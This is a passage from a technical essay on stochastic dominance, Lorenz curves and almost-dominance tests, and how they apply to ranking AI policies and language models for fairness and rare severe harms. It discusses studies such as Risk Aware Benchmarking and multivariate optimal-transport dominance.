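For incomes, L(0.2) = 0.05 means that the poorest fifth of people receive 5% of all income. With perfect equality, the curve is the straight line L(p) = p, and the *Gini coefficient* is twice the area between that line and the actual curve. One distribution Lorenz dominates another if its curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. Because the Lorenz curve is defined by dividing by the mean, it makes sense only if the mean is positive, and reading its values as shares also requires that no score be negative. Reward-model scores often violate both conditions.

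These curves reflect the idea of fairness in the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, which is that moving some amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the total stays the same and the two don't change places. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, give the example of moving 3 units within (8, 0) to get (5, 3). The running totals, starting from the worse-off person, go from 0 and 8 to 3 and 8, so the new distribution dominates. The reverse transfer, from a worse-off person to a better-off one, is what Rothschild and Stiglitz called a mean-preserving spread.

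Anthony Atkinson connected Lorenz curves to judgments of welfare in 1970. For distributions with equal means, the curves' rankings match those shared by all social welfare functions that add up everyone's utility using the same increasing concave utility function. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain that this was a surprise because economists had seen the Lorenz curve mainly as a description of inequality. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently proposed similar ideas in 1969, according to Aaberge and colleagues (2017). In 1983, Anthony Shorrocks used the generalised Lorenz curve to extend the result to distributions with different means. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, accordingly treats a higher generalised Lorenz curve and second-order dominance as the same condition.

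The difference between the two curves becomes important when means differ. Suppose three policies, J, K and M, serve two equally large groups of users, with the following average scores:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean | Worse-off group's share of the total | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 40 | 80 | 60 | 33.3% | 40, 120 |
| K | 55 | 65 | 60 | 45.8% | 55, 120 |
| M | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30, 60 |

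The ordinary Lorenz curve ranks M first, K second and J last. M gives both groups the same score, but both would be better off under J. A developer who used the ordinary curve to choose a policy could therefore improve a model's ranking by making it worse for everyone, as long as the better-served group lost a larger share of its score without falling behind. The generalised curve ranks K first, J second and M last. Both curves rank K above J because K is J with 15 points moved from group 2 to group 1, which leaves the mean unchanged. The ordinary curve, like the Gini coefficient, is a safe guide for choosing between policies only when their means are equal.

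### Treating groups as interchangeable

Sorting the scores discards which group received each one. An update that changed two groups' scores from (40, 80) to (80, 40) would leave both Lorenz curves unchanged, even though the first group's score would double and the second's would halve.

Because outcomes are sorted, a change of policy can count as an improvement even if it causes a loss for the group that ends up worse off. Michailidis and colleagues compare (4, 2) with (1, 3), neither of which is better for both groups. After sorting, they become (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the first is higher in both places. If a developer replaced a policy that gave (3, 1) with one that gave (2, 4), the curve would rise everywhere even though group 1 fell from 3 to 2.

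This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which group they will belong to, or who thinks no group has a special claim. But it ignores reasons that depend on who the groups are. For example, one group might be children, people who rely on the model for medical advice, or speakers of a language that earlier versions handled badly. A stricter test, *Pareto dominance*, requires every group to be at least as well off under the new policy. It is the equivalent, for groups, of dominance on every prompt. It protects every group from losses but leaves many more policies unranked, including J and K.

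If groups differ in size, giving each group one place in the sorted list of group scores makes a member of a small group count for more than a member of a large one. Each group can instead have a width on the horizontal axis equal to its share of users, but then a very small group has little effect on the curve except at its far left end. The scores must also be comparable across groups. If an automatic grader marks answers in one language more harshly than equally good answers in another, the curve will show an inequality that comes from the grader.

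### Training for Lorenz dominance

Michailidis and colleagues use Lorenz dominance in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, where each action earns a separate reward for every objective. In their main experiments, each objective is the benefit to one social group, so a policy's result is a list of expected rewards, one per group. The aim is to find a set of good policies for a person to choose from.

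The usual method keeps every policy that no other policy Pareto dominates. With many groups, this set can become very large, because a policy that neglects nine groups is kept if it is the best for the tenth. Keeping only the policies that no other policy Lorenz dominates usually gives a much smaller set. Michailidis and colleagues call their criterion Lorenz dominance, but it compares running totals without dividing by the mean. It is therefore generalised Lorenz dominance and would never rank M above J.

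They also introduce a parameter λ between 0 and 1. For each policy, they compute

λ × (sorted scores) + (1 − λ) × (running totals)

and compare the resulting lists entry by entry. At λ = 0, this is second-order dominance across groups. At λ = 1, it compares the sorted scores themselves, which is first-order dominance. Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising λ never removes a policy from the set of survivors.

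In the comparison of J and K, λ is the share of the better-off group's loss that K must restore to dominate J. At λ = 0, K dominates J because it moves 15 points to the worse-off group without lowering the total. At any higher λ, this transfer alone is not enough, and group 2 must get back at least 15λ of the 15 points it lost. At λ = 0.5, for example, K would need scores of 55 and 72.5.

The training algorithm, *Lorenz Conditioned Networks* (LCN), adapts an earlier method called Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN). A single neural network receives the current situation, the number of steps remaining and a desired reward for each group, and returns a probability for each possible action. Training repeats the following steps:

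1. Choose one of the best results found so far, meaning one that no stored result Lorenz dominates, and raise its rewards by a random amount.
2. Ask the network to achieve this more ambitious result, and store what it does and the rewards it actually earns.
3. Discard stored attempts that are far from the best results, with a penalty for attempts that are too similar to others.
4. Train the network to imitate the actions in the attempts that remain.

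PCN follows the same procedure with Pareto dominance. Because the desired rewards are an input, one trained network can act as many different policies.

The algorithm inherits a weakness of second-order dominance. As Michailidis and colleagues point out, (8, 0) has running totals of 0 and 8, while (3, 4) has 3 and 7, so neither dominates. A result that gives one group nothing remains undominated because its total is one unit higher, as B does against A. To counter this, two variants score stored attempts by their distance from a single reference point. LCN-Redist takes the attempt with the highest total and divides that total equally among the groups, while LCN-Mean uses the average of all undominated results. Both variants therefore rely on a preference for balance that dominance alone doesn't supply.

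The main test was planning a public transport line through Xi'an or Amsterdam. Michailidis and colleagues divided Xi'an into 841 cells and Amsterdam into 1,645, and sorted the cells into two to ten groups by average house price. The policy extended the line from cell to cell, for 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. Each group's reward was the percentage of its travel demand that the line satisfied. All methods trained for at most 30,000 steps.

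They compared the resulting sets of policies by three measures. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of possible results that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. *Expected utility* is the highest weighted score that any policy in the set achieves, averaged over many weightings of the groups. *Sen welfare* is the total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

In Xi'an, LCN had higher Sen welfare than PCN for every number of groups. This is the least surprising result, because Sen welfare is proportional to the area under the generalised Lorenz curve, so a policy that Lorenz dominates another also has higher Sen welfare. Hypervolume and expected utility do not directly reward equality. PCN did well on both with few groups, but LCN overtook it on hypervolume with more than four groups and on expected utility with more than six. PCN's hypervolume collapsed beyond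 seven groups. PCN's final set had fewer than ten policies with up to three groups and more than sixty with ten groups, while LCN's set stayed below ten throughout.

PCN probably did worse than LCN because it had to learn to imitate too many different trade-offs at once. If so, longer training might narrow the gap. The third method, GPI-LS, did much worse than both, but it was originally trained for more than 200,000 steps on larger problems. On Deep Sea Treasure, a small standard test in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against fuel, LCN and PCN had similar expected utilities, 53.76 and 53.82.

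As intended, the policies had high Sen welfare but covered a narrow range of trade-offs when λ was near 0, while hypervolume rose and Sen welfare fell when λ was near 1. A planner can therefore use λ to decide how much inequality to allow among the options before looking at particular transport lines.

Each group's score in this method is an expected reward, so it hides rare disasters within the group. This would be a problem for language models, though it isn't one in the transport experiments. If two groups both received policy B's distribution of outcomes, each would score 66.5. Each would score 60 under policy A, so B would dominate A across groups, even though 5% of B's responses to each group would be severely harmful. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* has the opposite limitation, because it tests second-order dominance on scores pooled over prompts and doesn't separate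 groups of users. A developer who cares about both problems could score each group by the average of its worst responses. Using the worst 5%, each group would score 60 under A and 0 under B, so A would dominate. The developer would then have to justify choosing 5%, since B would dominate again if the score used the worst half.

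## What to do when neither policy dominates

Policy A always gives a dull answer, while policy B gives a better answer 95% of the time and causes severe harm the other 5%. Neither first-order nor second-order dominance ranks one above the other. Both kinds of dominance are *partial orders*, which never form cycles but leave some pairs unranked.

Pairs in which neither policy dominates are common because second-order dominance requires both a mean and a worst outcome at least as high as the other policy's. The generalised Lorenz curve depends only on the worst outcomes when p is very small, and it equals the mean at p = 1. The curves therefore cross whenever the policy with the higher mean has the lower worst outcome, however rare that outcome is. If B's failure rate fell from 5% to one in a million, its mean would rise to almost 70, but A and B would still be incomparable.

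Dominance is even rarer when quality is measured in several ways. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) compared eight classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on 16 datasets and three measures of performance. First-order dominance ranked only two of the 28 pairs.

### Incomparable policies are not tied

Suppose every answer from A improves from 60 to 61. The new policy dominates A, but it is still incomparable with B. If A and B had been tied, any improvement to A would have put it ahead of B.

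When neither policy dominates, people disagree about which is better, even though they all satisfy the assumptions behind the order. With A and B, they disagree about whether the step down from a dull answer to severe harm is more than 19 times as large as the step up to a good one. A developer who reports only the means, 60 and 66.5, conceals this disagreement. Jansen and colleagues deliberately leave pairs unranked when the evidence doesn't support a clear distinction.

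But a developer usually has to release one model. If the evaluation is inconclusive, someone will choose by another rule, possibly an unwritten one.

A reasonable procedure is to discard every dominated policy and then openly state the judgement used to choose among the rest. With A, B and C, second-order dominance eliminates C, and a risk-averse developer loses nothing by dropping it. To choose between A and B, the developer has to take a position on the 19-fold ratio, and can publish that judgement so others can dispute it. A developer willing to assign a utility to every outcome can use expected utility as the tiebreaker.

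*PerfArena* (2026) takes the first step in comparing the speed and resource use of code written by language models. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. On one of the two benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 other models and shared the top level only with Claude Opus 5.5, leaving two candidates to discuss instead of thirteen. However, the rule treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie, which would be dangerous for rare harms. A model that caused a few more disasters than its rival could still dominate that rival if the sample was too small to confirm the difference.

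Comparing policies two at a time can also fail to rule out some that nobody should choose. Suppose policy N causes severe harm in 3% of cases, gives a dull answer in 50%, and gives a good one in 47%. Neither A nor B dominates it. But a developer who used A for half of requests and B for the other half would get severe harm in 2.5% of cases, dull answers in 50%, and good ones in 47.5%, which dominates N. Anyone who prefers higher scores therefore likes either A or B better than N, although they may disagree about which. Checking whether a mixture of other policies dominates each one removes policies like N.

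### Assuming more about people's preferences

If too many policies remain, we can rank more pairs by assuming more about the people who must agree on the ranking. For *third-order dominance*, we assume that they are risk-averse and that the value of an extra point falls more and more slowly as scores rise. One policy then dominates another if its mean is at least as high and its average squared shortfall, E[max(t − X, 0)²], is no larger at any target t.

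For example, suppose one policy scores 50 in three quarters of cases and 90 in the rest, while another scores 70 in three quarters of cases and 30 in the rest. Both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 17. Second-order dominance doesn't rank them, but third-order dominance favours the first, whose bad outcomes are less extreme.

Testing for third-order dominance or higher cannot rank A against B either. The utility function −exp(−k × score) satisfies the assumptions of every order for any positive k. It ranks B higher when k is close to 0, because the ranking then roughly follows mean score, but it ranks A higher when k is large and the ranking depends mostly on the worst outcomes.

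A tester can still get a verdict by accident, because of where the comparison stops. *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022) notes that testers in practice check higher-order dominance only over a limited range, and shows that this amounts to assuming a minimum level of risk aversion. Suppose a tester compares average squared shortfalls for targets up to 70, without separately comparing the means. A then dominates B, with an average of 100 against 245 at a target of 70. Neither policy ever scores above 70, but if the tester continues to a target of 100, the averages are 1,600 for A and 1,355 for B, so the two are incomparable again.

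Instead of raising the order, we can limit people's attitudes to risk directly. One family of orders lies between the first and the second. As *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) explains, a version from 2017 requires

γ × u′(y) ≤ u′(x) whenever x ≤ y,

where u′ is the value of an extra point and γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives first-order dominance, and γ = 1 gives second-order dominance. Values in between allow some appetite for risk, since a point higher up the scale may be worth up to 1/γ times as much as one lower down. A dominates C once γ reaches 2/3. So the case against C doesn't require strict risk aversion, only that no point is worth more than one and a half times any point below it.

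These orders can't rank A against B because each requires agreement from a group that includes every risk-averse person, and risk-averse people disagree about this pair. Ranking the two policies means excluding some of those people. In 1977, Jack Meyer proposed doing this by setting upper and lower limits on risk aversion. Among people for whom each point is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, those with a percentage below about 3% prefer B and those above it prefer A. If both limits fall on the same side of that figure, we can rank the policies, but the result depends on which side we chose. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, object that Meyer's approach doesn't indicate what the limits should be.

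### Using partial information about differences

*Generalised stochastic dominance*, which Jansen and colleagues use, starts with two lists of evaluators' judgements, either of which may be incomplete. The first ranks outcomes, and the second ranks differences between outcomes, such as "moving from a to b is at least as large an improvement as moving from c to d". X dominates Y if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that agrees with both lists. If the second list is empty, this is first-order dominance. If the second list is complete enough to fix the utility scale, it becomes a comparison of expected utilities.

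This could help with severe harms, which are hard to score. Suppose reviewers place three other outcomes between severe harm and a dull answer, and judge that each of the four steps up to the dull answer is at least as large as the step from a dull answer to a good one. Then severe harm is at least four times as far below a dull answer as a good answer is above it, so A dominates C, even though the reviewers haven't given any outcome a number. Ranking A above B in the same way would take 19 steps, and the reviewers would have to defend each one.

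In the comparison of classifiers, treating differences in the three measures as meaningful put one classifier clearly first, followed by two that could not be ranked against each other. Jansen and colleagues can also exclude utility functions that give some improvements almost no value. Even when they excluded as many of these functions as the method allowed, two pairs of classifiers remained incomparable.

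Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. For each of 50 prompts, they compared a human-written continuation with five from a small language model, each generated by a different way of choosing the next word. They treated differences in an automatic quality score as meaningful but used only the order of two people's ratings from 1 to 5. The human continuations were in the undominated set. This result is modest because it means only that no rival was better on every acceptable scale, and because the two raters were among the paper's authors. But the study shows how to combine ratings and automatic scores without making up weights for them.

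### Tolerating small violations

Leshno and Levy begin with a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 99% and nothing otherwise. Neither option dominates, because someone could value the first dollar and care nothing for the rest. They argue that such preferences are too extreme to prevent a ranking, and propose *almost stochastic dominance*, which ignores small violations of the dominance condition.

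For first-order dominance of X over Y, the *violation ratio* is

∫ max(Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p), 0) dp / ∫ |Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p)| dp,

where both integrals run from p = 0 to 1. The numerator is the area where X's quantile function lies below Y's, and the denominator is the whole area between them. X almost dominates Y if the ratio is no higher than a chosen cut-off ε, which must be below one half. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) treats the ratio itself as a measure of how far two distributions are from being ordered, and researchers have built statistical tests on it.

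B is 60 points behind A over the worst 5% of outcomes and 10 points ahead over the other 95%. The areas are 0.05 × 60 = 3 and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the ratio for B over A is 3/(3 + 9.5) = 0.24.

Leshno and Levy prove that X almost dominates Y exactly when X's average utility is at least as high as Y's for everyone who values no point more than 1/ε − 1 times as much as any other. At ε = 0.24, this limit is about 3.17. The loss from a dull answer to severe harm covers six times as many points as the gain from a dull answer to a good one, so within the limit it can matter at most 6 × 3.17 ≈ 19 times as much. People switch from B to A at this ratio. Someone who values points below 60 four times as much as points above it prefers A, but the rule doesn't consider that preference because it exceeds the limit.

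As ε approaches one half, the limit approaches 1, and the rule covers only people who value every point equally and therefore compare means. We can also see this from the areas. B's gains minus its losses, 9.5 − 3, equal its 6.5-point lead in the mean, so the ratio is below one half exactly when B's mean is higher. With a cut-off of one half, the unsquared first-order rule is therefore equivalent to comparing means. With a lower cut-off, it either picks the policy with the higher mean or picks neither, so it can never favour A over B.

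Whether a lower cut-off is reasonable depends on which preferences count as extreme. In the dollar example, the violation ratio is about one in a hundred million, and someone who prefers the certain dollar must value it about 99 million times as much, dollar for dollar, as the rest. With policies A and B, the people whose preferences the cut-off excludes may simply believe that poison instructions are much worse than a 60-point gap implies.

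Leshno and Levy also show that a small violation ratio means a small change to the distribution would produce true dominance. For B, that change is raising every 0 to 60. It is small only as measured by the score, since it would eliminate all of B's severe harms.

They say that ε is "determined subjectively" and suggest setting it by experiment, for example by raising a gamble's top prize until 95% of subjects choose the gamble. Developers could run a similar experiment with descriptions of model behaviour, although a value of ε found for money may not apply to harm.

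*Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) lets the tolerance vary along the scale. A developer could set it at 0.1 for scores below 60, which multiplies B's losses there by nine, to 27. B's gains would count as at least 9.5, and would stay close to that if the tolerance above 60 is close to one half. In that case, B no longer almost dominates A. But this version also keeps every tolerance below one half, so a policy still needs the higher mean to win. It can therefore leave the two policies unranked, but it can't rank A above B.

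### Three violation ratios for the same two policies

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* uses different ratios. Its first-order version squares the gap between the quantile functions before adding it up. Its second-order version squares the gap between the generalised Lorenz curves. The table gives the results for A and B with a cut-off of one half. The last column shows how low the score for severe harm must be for each ratio to favour A.

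| Violation ratio | B over A | A over B | Favoured policy | Favours A if severe harm scores below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, unsquared | 0.24 | 0.76 | B | −130 |
| First-order, squared | 0.65 | 0.35 | A | 16 |
| Second-order, squared | 0.10 | 0.90 | B | −33 |

Squaring the gaps reverses the first-order result because a 60-point gap then counts 36 times as much as a 10-point gap. B's losses become 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 and its gains 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the ratio of losses to the total is 180/275 = 0.65. Many people may like this reversal, but the squared ratio no longer corresponds to a group of people who all agree on which policy is better.

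Without that link, the rule can produce cycles. Suppose three policies each have three equally likely scores. The first scores 11, 21 or 28, the second 9, 22 or 29, and the third 10, 20 or 30. At matching quantiles, the first policy leads the second by 2 points once and trails by 1 point twice, so its squared violation ratio is (1 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. The ratio is the same for the second policy against the third and for the third against the first. Each policy therefore almost dominates the next at any cut-off of 1/3 or higher, although all three have a mean of 20.

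*Risk Aware Benchmarking* notes that a single cut-off may not rank several models consistently. Its *relative* version averages each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranks the lowest average first. This avoids cycles in the ranking and needs no cut-off, but with only two models it is equivalent to a cut-off of one half. With more than two, the ranking depends on which models are in the pool, as it does with mean win rate. In a pool of A, B and C, the first-order averages are 0.22 for A and 0.33 for B, so A ranks first. If we add a copy of B whose good answers score 69 instead of 70, the averages become 0.25 for A and 0.22 for B, so B ranks first.

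Leshno and Levy claimed that their version of almost second-order dominance captured the shared preferences of all risk-averse people except the extreme ones, but *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample. One gamble pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise, while another pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. The first almost dominates the second under the original definition with ε = 0.2, yet Tzeng and colleagues constructed a utility function within the permitted class that gives the second a higher expected utility.

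Their corrected definition compares the areas between the two average-shortfall curves and separately requires a mean at least as high. In the counterexample, the violation ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.375. This definition does correspond to a group of people, those whose utility curves bend by similar amounts all along the scale. But the result again depends on where the scale ends. If it stops at 70, the ratio for B over A is 0.81, which is too high for B to almost dominate A, and A cannot almost dominate B because its mean is lower. If the scale continues to 100, the ratio is 0.30, so B almost dominates A at any cut-off from 0.30 up. The longer scale favours B because a utility curve that keeps bending but never turns down before 100 must still be rising at 70, so good answers are worth more.

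The squared second-order ratio in *Risk Aware Benchmarking* favours B even more. B's generalised Lorenz curve falls at most 3 points below A's, at p = 0.05, because a 60-point loss on 5% of outcomes lowers the running total by only 3. The curves cross at p = 0.35, and B's ends 6.5 points higher. The squared areas are about 1.05 against B and 9.15 in its favour, which gives the ratio of 0.10.

That is low enough to pass at two of the three cut-offs used in the paper's experiments, 0.25 and 0.4, but not at 0.08. Strict second-order dominance is persuasive because every risk-averse person would agree with its ranking. Risk-averse people can disagree with the relaxed test. Here it ranks the only policy that ever causes severe harm above the other, and many of them would choose the other one.

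## Testing dominance on samples from language models

So far we have assumed that we know exactly how often each policy earns each score. In practice, a tester has a few thousand scored responses from each policy and must infer dominance from them. This is hardest at the bottom of the distribution, where the samples contain the fewest responses.

### Why no sample can confirm strict dominance

Economists usually test for dominance by assuming that it holds and looking for evidence against it. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that finding no evidence against dominance doesn't establish it, because the sample may be too small. To confirm that policy X dominates policy Y, a tester has to reject the hypothesis that it doesn't.

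Davidson and Duclos show that a test on samples cannot establish dominance at every score if scores vary continuously. Suppose we draw n responses from each policy, and X is ahead at every quantile of the samples. The lowest score then belongs to Y. At that score, Y's cumulative share is 1/n and X's is 0. The difference is 1/n and its standard error is almost exactly the same, so their ratio is about 1 however large n is. A test at the 5% level needs a ratio of at least 1.645. Because dominance has to hold at every score, falling short at this one is enough to prevent the test from concluding that X dominates Y.

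*Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) explains that no valid test at the 5% level can do better than one that ignores the data and confirms dominance at random 5% of the time. To see why, suppose X dominates Y, then alter X so that one response in a million scores below anything Y produces. The altered version doesn't dominate Y, but 99.5% of the time a sample of 5,000 of its responses would contain none of the bad ones and would look just like a sample from the original. A test that often confirmed dominance for the original would therefore confirm it almost as often for the altered version, where it is false.

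The result doesn't apply if only a few scores are possible. B and C each score either 0 or 70, so B dominates C if it fails less often, and a few hundred responses from each would show that B's 5% failure rate is lower than C's 20%. But we have to know in advance that scores below 0 are impossible.

Davidson and Duclos recommend testing *restricted dominance*, which compares the distributions only over a chosen range of scores. They draw on a view of poverty in which everyone below some survival line counts as equally deprived. For language models, this would mean treating all responses below some line as equally bad, so a reply that endangers one person would count the same as a reply that endangers thousands.

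Even then, the range can't start very low. Suppose k of Y's responses fall below the line and none of X's do. If the samples were the same size and the policies were equally likely to score that low, all k would come from Y with probability 1/2ᵏ, which first drops below 5% at k = 5. With 5,000 responses from each policy, we therefore can't confirm a difference that appears in fewer than five (0.1%) of Y's responses.

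The other option is to tolerate small violations of dominance. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues describe two measures of violation, and we can use samples to show that the true value of either is below a chosen limit. The first is the share of quantiles at which the supposedly better distribution has the lower value. In one of their examples, a new distribution has a higher mean than the old one but is lower over the worst 25% of outcomes. The second measure is the smallest share of outcomes we would have to discard from each distribution for the rest to satisfy dominance.

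For B over A, both measures are 5%, and they stay at 5% no matter how low a score severe harm receives. A tester who set a tolerance of 6% would therefore rank B above A. The tolerance makes the test possible by letting it leave out a small part of the distribution, but rare severe harms can fall entirely within that part.

### Almost stochastic order for neural networks

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, used a dominance test with a tolerance to compare neural networks. Retraining a network from a different random starting point can change its accuracy, so they compared the distributions of accuracy over many training runs. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, repeat one of their examples, in which two training algorithms, Adam and RMSprop, produced networks that label parts of speech. Neither algorithm dominates the other, because Adam had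 the higher mean accuracy (92.24% against 91.90%) and the better worst run, while RMSprop had the higher median (93.49% against 93.19%) and the better best run.

The test, called *almost stochastic order*, uses the first-order violation ratio with squared gaps. Eustasio del Barrio and colleagues had shown in 2018 that the sample estimate of this ratio is approximately normal when samples are large. The tester calculates

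upper limit = ratio in the sample + 1.645 × standard error

and declares a winner if this limit is below a cut-off. The standard error comes from the *bootstrap*. The tester repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed scores, recalculates the ratio each time and measures how much it varies.

Dror and colleagues applied the test to 510 earlier comparisons of networks that label words. With a cut-off of one half, it gave a winner in every case. Requiring a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation gave a winner in 49% of cases, and requiring strict stochastic order gave one in only 1%.

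The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because the ratios for the two directions add up to 1. Unless they are equal, one of them is below one half, and only sampling error can prevent a decision. Dror and colleagues also state that the two upper limits add up to 1, so that one side must win. But their formula adds a margin of error to the ratio in each direction, so the limits add up to more than 1, and both can exceed one half when data are scarce.

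Ulmer and colleagues turned the test into a software package and checked it on simulated data. When both samples came from the same distribution, it wrongly ranked one above the other no more often than five established tests did, and this error became rarer as the samples grew. But it missed real differences more often. They recommend a cut-off of 0.2 as a compromise. At that cut-off, A and B would remain unranked however much data we collected, because the lower of their two ratios is 0.35.

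### From single responses to a ranking of models

Each observation in these tests is a whole training run. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* instead takes each observation from a single response, so the distribution describes what users might receive. It also adds a second-order test and a procedure for ranking many models on several metrics:

1. Pool every model's scores on each metric, and replace each score with its rank in the pool, from 0 to 1.
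2. Combine each response's ranks into one score by taking their weighted geometric mean.
3. Calculate the violation ratio for every pair of models, and average each model's ratios over its rivals.
4. Use the bootstrap to estimate the standard error of the difference between each two models' averages.
5. Declare that one model beats another if its average is lower by more than the margin of error.
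6. Rank the models by how many of these tests they win, a method called the *Borda count*.

The margin in step 5 has to allow for the number of tests. With twelve models and a 5% chance of error in each test, a few false winners would be likely, so the procedure divides the 5% by the square of the number of models, a version of the *Bonferroni correction*. For twelve models, the error rate for each test is about 0.035%, and a difference must exceed about 3.4 standard errors instead of 1.645.

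The geometric mean in step 2 penalises low ranks more than an ordinary average would, but not by much when there are many metrics. Suppose there are eight equally weighted metrics. A response that ranks in the worst 1% for safety and at 0.9 on the other seven gets a combined score of 0.51, slightly higher than the 0.50 for a response with the middle rank on all eight. Ranks also discard severity, as they do in a win rate, so the second-order test that follows penalises low ranks rather than serious harm.

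The paper also tests the *empirical copula*, which scores a response by the share of pooled responses that it beats on every metric at once. This accounts for how the metrics vary together, but a response rarely beats another on all of them. If eight metrics were independent, a response with the middle rank on each would beat only 0.4% of the pool. The empirical copula also takes 1.5 hours to compute on 5,000 test items, while the geometric mean takes less than a second.

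The procedure in steps 3 to 5 resamples each model's scores separately, although all the models answered the same items. If the models tend to fail on the same items, this will usually overstate the uncertainty in the differences between their scores, so the test will miss some real differences. A more serious problem is that the theorem behind the second-order test requires scores to have a density f for which f′/f³ is bounded. When scores have a limited range, such a density can't come arbitrarily close to zero. The condition therefore excludes distributions that thin out gradually towards the worst scores, which is the shape we'd expect rare harms to produce.

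Step 6 turns a partial order back into a complete one. The Borda count ranks two incomparable models by how many other models each one beats, so their order depends on which other models are in the pool, even when the evidence about the two stays the same. For example, A and B both second-order dominate C, so with strict dominance they tie at one win each. Adding a policy that always scores 55 puts A first, because A dominates it and B doesn't. Adding instead a policy that scores 0 in 10% of cases and 70 otherwise puts B first, because only B dominates it. Jansen and colleagues object to ranking classifiers by combined ranks for the same reason, citing earlier work in which adding classifiers reversed the order of the original ones.

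### Flan-T5 and the Mix-Instruct results

The main experiment in *Risk Aware Benchmarking* used twelve small models from 2022 and 2023, which are now outdated. The models had answered 5,000 test items from Mix-Instruct, a dataset of instructions with reference answers, and eight automatic metrics compared their responses with the references. The table shows the ranks of five of the models. The first three rows use the combined score from step 2, and the last row uses judgments by ChatGPT.

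| Ranking method | Open Assistant | LLaMA 7B | Flan-T5 | StableLM | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| First-order dominance | 1 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Second-order dominance | 1 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Second-order dominance, ChatGPT scores | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Because Flan-T5 fell from sixth place to last, the paper concludes that mean win rate overlooks a model's failures. But Flan-T5's rank also depends on how the metrics are combined. When the researchers tested first-order dominance on each metric separately and then merged the eight rankings, Flan-T5 came eighth.

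How much the contrast proves also depends on which of the paper's two formulas for "mean win rate" produced the ranking. One counts the rivals with a lower mean score, which ranks models exactly by their means. If that formula put Flan-T5 sixth, its average was respectable and its bad responses lowered its place in the dominance ranking. The other counts the items on which a model does at least as well as every rival. A model can often be the best and still have a poor average, so if the paper used this formula, comparing means might have revealed Flan-T5's weakness just as well.

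To validate the method, the researchers compared its rankings with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments. For each item, ChatGPT had compared the models' responses in pairs and judged one better, both good, or both bad. The researchers converted these verdicts into a score for each response and ranked the models by second-order dominance of the scores. They measured agreement by *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

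The published ranks give a tau of 0.73 for second-order dominance, which reverses 9 of the 66 pairs, and 0.52 for mean win rate, which reverses 16. This comparison favours second-order methods because the reference ranking is second-order, but that bias doesn't explain the whole difference. First-order dominance also reverses 9 pairs. If we instead use the paper's first-order ranking of ChatGPT's scores as the reference, the two dominance methods reverse 7 pairs each and mean win rate still reverses 16.

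The comparison omits ChatGPT's own mean win rate, which would have been an easy reference to include. The conversion scores each response as twice its wins minus twice its losses, so averaging the scores ranks the models exactly by mean win rate. The conversion also scores both "both good" and "both bad" as zero, which discards the verdicts' only information about whether a response was bad in itself. A low score means that a response lost to its rivals, whether or not it was harmful. The experiment therefore shows that dominance tests on automatic metrics can approximate a judge's ranking, but it isn't evidence that they detect severe harm.

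### Testing several metrics together

Combining metrics before testing can hide how they vary together. Suppose half of one policy's responses are both helpful and safe, and the other half are neither. Half of another policy's responses are helpful but unsafe, and the other half are safe but unhelpful. Each metric has the same distribution under both policies, but only the first policy produces responses that are both helpful and safe.

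*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) tests all the metrics jointly. Policy X dominates policy Y in this sense if we can pair their responses so that, in every pair, X's response is at least as good as Y's on every metric. In the example, neither policy dominates the other, because the first policy's best responses are better than all of the second's and its worst responses are worse than all of them.

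When no perfect matching exists, the method finds the one with the smallest total violation. If this violation is estimated directly from n responses, the error in the worst case shrinks like n^(−1/d) for d metrics, so halving it with nine metrics takes 512 times as many responses. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty that spreads the matches out, which makes the error shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n.

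On the Mix-Instruct data, this time with nine metrics, the joint test agreed with a ranking of ChatGPT's scores better than either method that combines the metrics first. That ranking was again based on dominance, in this case first-order. Rioux and colleagues suggest that the joint test did better because it captures dependence between the metrics, but their choice of penalty makes this uncertain. They penalized a shortfall of z on one metric by log(1 + e^(0.2z)), which is nearly linear for gaps much smaller than five units. If the penalty were exactly linear, every matching would have the same total penalty, which would depend only on the difference in means. So unless the metrics had large gaps, the test may have come close to comparing averages.

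### The toxicity experiment

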